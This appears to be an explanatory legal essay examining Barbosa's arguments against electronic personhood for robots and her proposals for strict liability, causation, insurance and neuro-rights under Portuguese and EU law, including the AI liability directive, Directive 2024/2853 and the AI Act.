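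Barbosa is right about the driver, but company law does protect shareholders from the cost of wrongful harm. If the company cannot pay the injured pedestrian in full, its shareholders normally owe nothing more. The driver's personal liability also doesn't help in the cases that prompted the proposal, in which an autonomous system causes harm and no human being has done anything wrong. Whether an electronic person shields human beings from liability depends on whether its liability replaces theirs or is added to it.

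### An accident costing €200,000

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist and causes €200,000 of harm. The robot is an electronic person, and the law required the firm that owns it to give it €50,000.

If only the robot is liable, the cyclist receives €50,000 and bears the remaining €150,000 herself. If the firm is also liable, even without fault, it pays the €150,000. Together with the €50,000 endowment it gave the robot, the firm has then spent €200,000, the same as if the robot were legally a thing. If an insurer covers the full €200,000, the cyclist receives all of it, whether the policy is in the robot's name or the firm's.

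| Who is liable | Robot's fund pays | Firm pays after the accident | Insurer pays | Cyclist bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | €50,000 | €0 | €0 | €150,000 |
| Robot and firm | €50,000 | €150,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Robot only, fully insured | €0 | €0 | €200,000 | €0 |
| Firm only, fully insured (the robot is a thing) | €0 | €0 | €200,000 | €0 |

Legal personality helps the cyclist in some circumstances. If the firm goes bankrupt, its other creditors cannot take the robot's €50,000. If the firm is liable only for fault and was not at fault, she would get nothing without the robot's fund. But strict liability would entitle her to the whole €200,000 even if the firm was not at fault, and compulsory insurance would protect her even if the firm went bankrupt.

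Insurance can cover harm caused by a robot without the robot being a person, because legislators can make the firm liable or require the insurer to pay whenever the robot causes harm. A defender of electronic personhood might otherwise argue that liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable, so the robot has to be a person before the insurer owes anything.

Barbosa's objection that a robot has no assets fails if the law requires someone to give it some. A new company has no assets either until somebody puts some in, and many legal systems let people found one with almost no capital. A car that could be liable would also have to be able to own property, as the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller points out in a comment that Barbosa cites, but legislators could allow that.

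Endowment also makes personality largely unnecessary, because a separate fund does not need a person to own it. Ehrhardt Júnior and Silva (2020), in *Pessoa e sujeito de direito*, explain that Brazilian law lets the estates of bankrupt and dead people hold rights and duties without being persons. They found no sufficient basis for electronic personality in Brazil and thought it reasonable to keep treating AI as a thing.

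The delivery firm could even set up a subsidiary with €50,000 to own this one robot. The subsidiary would limit the firm's losses much as an electronic person would. This weakens the case for a new status, but if Barbosa accepts the subsidiary, she also needs to explain why limiting the firm's liability through the robot itself would be contrary to the meaning of law. She could say that a company has human directors, who remain liable for their own wrongs. However, a law on electronic persons could require a human manager with the same responsibility.

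### Pinto Monteiro's open question

Pinto Monteiro left the question of electronic personality open. He asked who would have to finance a robot's fund, and mentioned owners, manufacturers and even the robots themselves, depending on the benefits they brought. He wrote mainly about contracts, where personality would have consequences that Barbosa does not discuss.

Under article 800 of the Portuguese Civil Code, someone who uses other people to perform a contract is liable for their acts as if they were his or her own. The article refers to persons, so Pinto Monteiro thought it could cover robots only by a "very generous" analogy (in translation). He remarked that electronic personality might help overcome this difficulty. Teubner makes the same point about the German rule on helpers.

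But article 800 also lets the parties agree in advance to exclude this liability. Pinto Monteiro reads it as letting them exclude more liability for independent helpers than for employees, including liability for gross negligence and intentional wrongs. If an autonomous robot counted as an independent helper, a firm could use a contract clause to exclude liability for the robot's failures even where it could not do so for its own. Personality could therefore make the firm liable for the robot while making that liability easier to exclude.

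Pinto Monteiro did not accept this result for existing robots, because nobody can blame a robot for anything. He wanted courts to ask whether the firm itself was at fault, and to presume that it was unless it proved otherwise. An exclusion clause would protect the firm only against liability for slight negligence. He advised legislators to think the problems through before acting, because he preferred a gap in the law to a bad law.

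### Proposals since 2025

In its discussion paper *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission of England and Wales (2025) described legal personality for some AI systems as a "perhaps radical" option but made no recommendation. The reasons it listed in favour included filling gaps in liability and encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability. The reasons it listed against were close to Barbosa's. Developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and it would be complicated to let the systems hold the funds needed to pay claims.

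The Law Commission also suggested that AI systems might have an incentive to develop safely if they could be held liable. This would work only if the prospect of losing money changed how a system behaved. Otherwise the incentive has to act on the people who build and use the system, and limiting their losses weakens that incentive. In the example above, a firm that can lose only €50,000 has less reason to prevent a €200,000 accident than one that must pay the full amount.

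The Law Commission expected that, if the owners of AI systems had limited liability, the law would impose conditions like those for English companies, which must register, name their directors and file annual accounts. It added that legal personality would leave other questions open, such as whether to judge an AI system's care by the standard of a reasonable human professional. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission concluded that it was not clear whether any existing system was advanced enough for legal personality, but that the option was "likely increasingly to be considered".

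The Law Commission mentioned temples in India and a river in New Zealand as evidence that legal personality can extend beyond human beings and companies. These examples fit Barbosa's theory if the law made the temples and the river persons for the sake of the communities that revere them, but would count against it if the law was protecting the river for its own sake.

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, advocates limited legal personhood as a "functional instrument", but he also appeals to uncertainty about whether AI systems are conscious. He relies on the precautionary principle that the risk of serious harm can justify action before the evidence is complete. For harm to humans, this principle supports compulsory insurance at least as well as personhood. But a conscious system might have interests of its own, and Barbosa's functional test covers only human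 interests. The law could still protect the system's interests without making it a person who can owe damages, just as it forbids cruelty to animals without making them liable for the harm they do.

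## What Barbosa proposes instead

Barbosa wants people and companies to remain liable for harm that autonomous systems cause, which would require legislators to extend the existing liability rules. She also wants the law to limit what people may build and what they may do to a human mind.

### Where the existing rules fall short

Barbosa discusses the problem most fully in her article on robo-advisers, online platforms that use algorithms to recommend investments or to invest a client's money automatically. If a client follows such advice and loses €20,000, can she recover the money, and from whom?

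The firm that runs the platform may be at fault, for example because it overlooked a programming error or left the system open to hackers. Portuguese law helps the client by presuming fault in several situations, including breach of contract. But the firm can rebut the presumption by proving that it took proper care, and it may well have taken proper care if the loss came from the system's normal, autonomous operation.

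Product liability requires a defect, and there may be none when the harm comes from what a machine has learned, as with the self-driving car. Barbosa agrees with the Portuguese jurist Calvão da Silva that software is a product, and she gives examples of defects, such as a missing safety button or a failure to warn users of a danger. But under the Portuguese decree-law of 1989, the producer can avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, or that the science of the time could not have revealed it. Both defences are easier to invoke when the product changes after sale. The client would lose even without them, because her loss is purely financial and the decree-law covers only death, personal injury and damage to things in private use.

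Electronic personhood would make this worse. Barbosa points out that a product is a thing, so a robot with legal personality could no longer be a product, and the rules on producers would stop applying to it. Legislators could make an exception, but they would then be treating the robot as both a person and a thing.

### Who should answer for the harm

Barbosa would keep fault liability where somebody was at fault and add new strict liability rules. Producers would remain liable for defects in design and programming and for missing information, but their liability would extend to purely financial loss. They would also be liable after the sale if they failed to keep control of necessary updates.

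Barbosa proposes that whoever benefits from a robot should answer for the special danger it creates. She takes the term "operator" from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which reported to the European Commission in 2019. An operator controls the risk of using the system and benefits from its use. The term covers owners, users and the "backend provider", the company that continuously defines the system's features and supplies essential support. With a self-driving car, both the owner and the company running its software could be operators, so a court would not have to decide that only one of them had control.

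Barbosa wants strict liability for only some AI systems. It may not suit an algorithm that maps roads for self-driving cars, because everybody uses the algorithm alike, and strict liability rests on the idea that those who gain from a particular danger should bear its cost. Systems that operate in private settings may also fall outside the rule. The expert group recommended strict liability for technologies that operate in non-private environments and "may typically cause significant harm", and Barbosa thinks robo-advisers fit this description.

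They fit it less well than delivery robots do. Investments can lose value even when nothing has gone wrong, so a court would have to separate losses caused by bad advice from losses caused by a falling market. Otherwise, the firm would be insuring its clients against the market. To separate them, the court would need a standard of good advice, and its inquiry would come close to asking whether the firm had been negligent.

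In contract law, Barbosa treats a robot as an instrument of the firm that uses it to perform its obligations, so the robot's failure is the firm's own. She therefore doesn't need to apply article 800, the rule on helpers, by analogy, as Pinto Monteiro considered doing. The firm could still avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault, so she wants legislators to provide for contractual liability without fault. This would give the other party to the contract much the same protection as Teubner's limited personality for software agents.

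In the same article she considers Pagallo's "digital peculium", a modern version of the Roman slave's fund, with the same limit on liability. She objects that a machine cannot be blamed, so the fund would have to pay without fault. That would be a form of strict liability, for which the law needs no new category. She does not object to the limit itself, since strict liability usually has a ceiling too.

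### When nobody can tell what caused the harm

A rule about who is liable does not help a victim who cannot prove where the harm came from. In her Academy lecture, Barbosa gives the example of software that one company writes and another updates. If it fails, the fault may lie in the original program or in the update. In *IA, Riscos e Responsabilidade* (2024), she adds that companies keep their algorithms secret and that even the programmers of a deep learning system cannot reconstruct how it reached a decision.

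Lawyers commonly test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Barbosa has argued since a 2013 book that courts should instead ask whether the harm belongs to the defendant's "sphere of risk". Where liability is strict, legislators define this sphere in advance, and it includes any harm in which the danger they had in mind comes about. If liability depends on fault, the sphere arises when someone breaches a duty and so increases a risk, and it includes the harm that compliance could have prevented. The court interprets the rule or duty to see what kind of harm it was meant to prevent, rather than calculating how probable the connection was. It then compares the defendant's sphere with those of the victim and any third party.

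Suppose a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, and the cause may be the original program, a later update or the data the car collected, each the responsibility of a different company. Under the traditional approach, the pedestrian may lose against all three because she cannot prove which of them caused the accident. Barbosa would make them jointly liable, so she could claim the full amount from any of them. A company could avoid liability by proving that the harm did not come from its own risk or from a breach of its duties.

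This puts the burden of opacity on those who control the system and gives them a reason to make it easier to inspect. It is harder to justify against a small company that supplied one update and has no access to the others' code, since that company may be no more able than the pedestrian to prove what happened. The pedestrian still has to show that the algorithm played some part in the accident, which Barbosa regards as a problem of fact that no legal test of causation can solve.

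Her approach also covers hacking. She mentions a German warning about a car whose radio software could have let outsiders into its control systems. If an operator has a duty to close such a gap, that duty exists to stop intruders, so the operator cannot escape liability by blaming the intruder.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Barbosa objects to a compensation fund because it can pay victims without anyone establishing who was responsible, although this seems to let it avoid all these difficulties. The Parliament's 2016 draft report had suggested a fund for harm that insurance did not cover or for which nobody could be found liable, and the 2017 resolution extended the idea to other cases. In her paper for the Centro de Direito do Consumo, Barbosa replies that a fund which does not act as a last resort always removes responsibility, and with it the law itself, from the solution. For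 her, law depends on people answering for what they do, but when a fund pays first, payment depends only on who has suffered a loss.

A compensation fund is compatible with this view if it pays only after the search for a liable person or an insurer has failed. Barbosa accepts such a fund without enthusiasm, and in a footnote to the same paper she calls the merit of liability funds doubtful. The contents page of her book lists these funds under the liability of AI systems themselves, next to the question of whether such systems are moral agents.

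Her objection does not apply to a fund that compensates the victim at once and then recovers the money from whoever was liable. The victim would not have to wait for a long trial, and the responsible person would still pay in the end. The objection is stronger against a fund with no right of recovery, especially if all manufacturers contribute the same amount however safe their robots are.

Insurance also spreads the cost of accidents, but Barbosa welcomed the Parliament's later proposal for compulsory insurance because it came with rules that attribute harm on the basis of risk. An insurer pays on behalf of someone who is liable and can charge more for a dangerous system. Her Coimbra colleague Matos (2021), in *Sociedade de Informação, Responsabilidade Civil e Seguros*, links compulsory insurance for robots with compulsory registration, which could help victims find out whose robot harmed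 them.

### European liability law after 2017

The European institutions moved away from electronic personhood soon after the 2017 resolution. The 2019 expert group considered such personhood unnecessary, and Barbosa cites the group's report as close to her own position. In October 2020 the Parliament proposed a regulation on liability for AI, and Barbosa praised the proposal for dropping the idea that an AI system could itself be liable.

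Under the 2020 proposal, operators of listed high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, with force majeure (an unforeseeable outside event) as their only defence. For all other systems, the law would have presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could have rebutted this by showing that it had chosen, monitored and updated the system carefully, but not by blaming the system's autonomy. It would also have had to pay for harm caused by a hacker who was untraceable or had no money.

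This was close to what Barbosa had recommended earlier that year, though she had reservations. Compensation under strict liability is usually capped, so victims may not recover their full losses, and the proposal barely addressed causation. She also thinks fault liability fits the meaning of law better, because it ties the duty to pay to blame. She still considers strict liability justified for AI, where harm can occur even when everyone has been careful. *Analysis of the Resolution of the European Parliament from October 20th 2020* also concludes that the Parliament's approach was fairer than the one that followed.

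In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive based on fault. It reasoned that the products most likely to justify strict liability were not yet widely available, and it left member states free to adopt stricter rules. The directive would help victims mainly through a presumption of causation. If a victim proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, and that the output had caused the harm, the court would presume that the breach had caused the output.

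The Commission's presumption concerned the link between the breach and the output, which is hidden inside the system. Barbosa objected that it was unclear what remained to be presumed once the victim had proved that the output caused the harm, but that proof concerns a later link. Her better objection is that the Commission mixed a question about the purpose of the duty with a question about probability, and that a victim who cannot see inside the system may be unable to show even what was probable.

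The proposal never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims, and Portuguese courts would have to decide whether to adopt an approach to causation like Barbosa's.

The AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems. For example, they must use suitable training data, keep automatic records and make human oversight possible. Barbosa argues that when a company breaches such a duty, a court can presume fault and attribute to the company the harm that the duty was meant to prevent. She is less certain whether a victim could still challenge a system that the Act presumes to comply with its requirements.

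Legislators did adopt a new law on producers, Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Portugal and the other member states have until that date to transpose it. The directive expressly treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn when judging whether it is defective, and producers can be liable for defects that arise after sale from updates, or from missing updates, within their control. These rules match what Barbosa proposed in 2020. But the directive also allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely, which keeps the reasoning from probability that she criticises.

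The client who lost €20,000 still has no claim under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It also does not compensate discrimination as such. Barbosa (2021) had already found some remedies for discriminatory results weak in her work on profiling and automated decisions.

Barbosa also points to harm caused when an algorithm corrupts its own data even though everyone has fulfilled their duties. The new directive may help if the product was defective and somebody was injured, but EU law has no general rule making the operator liable without fault. She finds such a rule in Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023, which would make suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. She criticises the bill for limiting each party's liability to its share in causing the damage, because that share is often impossible to determine.

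### Limits on technology

Liability rules deal with harm after it has happened. In the closing pages of her paper for the Centro de Direito do Consumo, Barbosa says lawyers should both write rules for a world with robots and set limits on what people may create.

Barbosa suggests a law to regulate research in robotics and AI, not stop it, alongside the rules on liability. She takes the principles of precaution, reversibility, safety and responsibility from the 2017 resolution. As she describes it, reversibility would require that any action of a robot can be undone. This is a sensible requirement for a program that deletes files, but it cannot be met for physical events such as a collision with a cyclist.

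Barbosa would ban merging a human mind with a computer, and she urges special caution with technology that changes the body or mind, such as chips that read thoughts. She compares the practices she would forbid to lobotomy. Her general test is whether a practice leads to a loss of human dignity, which gives an engineer little guidance.

In the Academy lecture, Barbosa more specifically proposes limiting people's right to make decisions about their own bodies by weighing risk against benefit, examining the purpose of the intervention and asking whether it involves a loss of humanity. She would forbid all eugenic practices. She also distinguishes technology that diagnoses, prevents or treats illness from technology that enhances people to turn them into someone different. An implant that lets a paralysed patient move would be acceptable. An implant that restores memory is a harder case if the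 same device could give a healthy person extraordinary memory.

For ordinary uses of AI, she asks for rules that protect personal data, which she calls the raw material of machine learning. She also asks for duties of information and transparency to keep people from being trapped in echo chambers. She would restrict systems that pose an unacceptable risk, and she wants the rules to be flexible enough for generative AI because she fears people will become passive recipients of its output.

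The AI Act covers part of this programme. It prohibits certain manipulative techniques, some forms of social scoring and, with exceptions, systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Barbosa notes that such duties help people understand what they are dealing with, but leave trade secrets protected and cannot remove the opacity of deep learning. They also do little about echo chambers, since a person who knows that an algorithm selects the news can still see only one side of it.

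### Neuro-rights

Devices that connect the brain to a machine may one day allow others to read or manipulate mental states. In the lecture, Barbosa adopts four "neuro-rights" from the bioethics literature:

- **Cognitive liberty** is the right to decide freely whether to use brain-machine interfaces, without the state or companies manipulating one's mental states.
- **Mental privacy** protects brain data against unauthorised access.
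- **Mental integrity** protects mental activity against manipulation through neurotechnology.
- **Continuity of personal identity and mental life** protects people against changes that others make to who they are.

Barbosa places these rights within the general right of personality, through which Portuguese civil law already protects the human person as a whole, so she does not think they need a new foundation. A court could therefore stop a company from collecting brain data without permission even if no statute mentioned neurotechnology. The general right is less helpful where consent is doubtful, such as when an employer asks staff to wear a headset that measures their attention. Barbosa accepts that the four rights need more precise content, which legislators could supply for such cases.

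The right to cognitive liberty is also in tension with her proposed ban on merging mind and machine, because someone might freely choose to merge them. She answers that dignity includes responsibility as well as autonomy, so the law may protect people even against their own choices. A liberal critic would accept this argument more readily for an irreversible procedure than for a removable implant.
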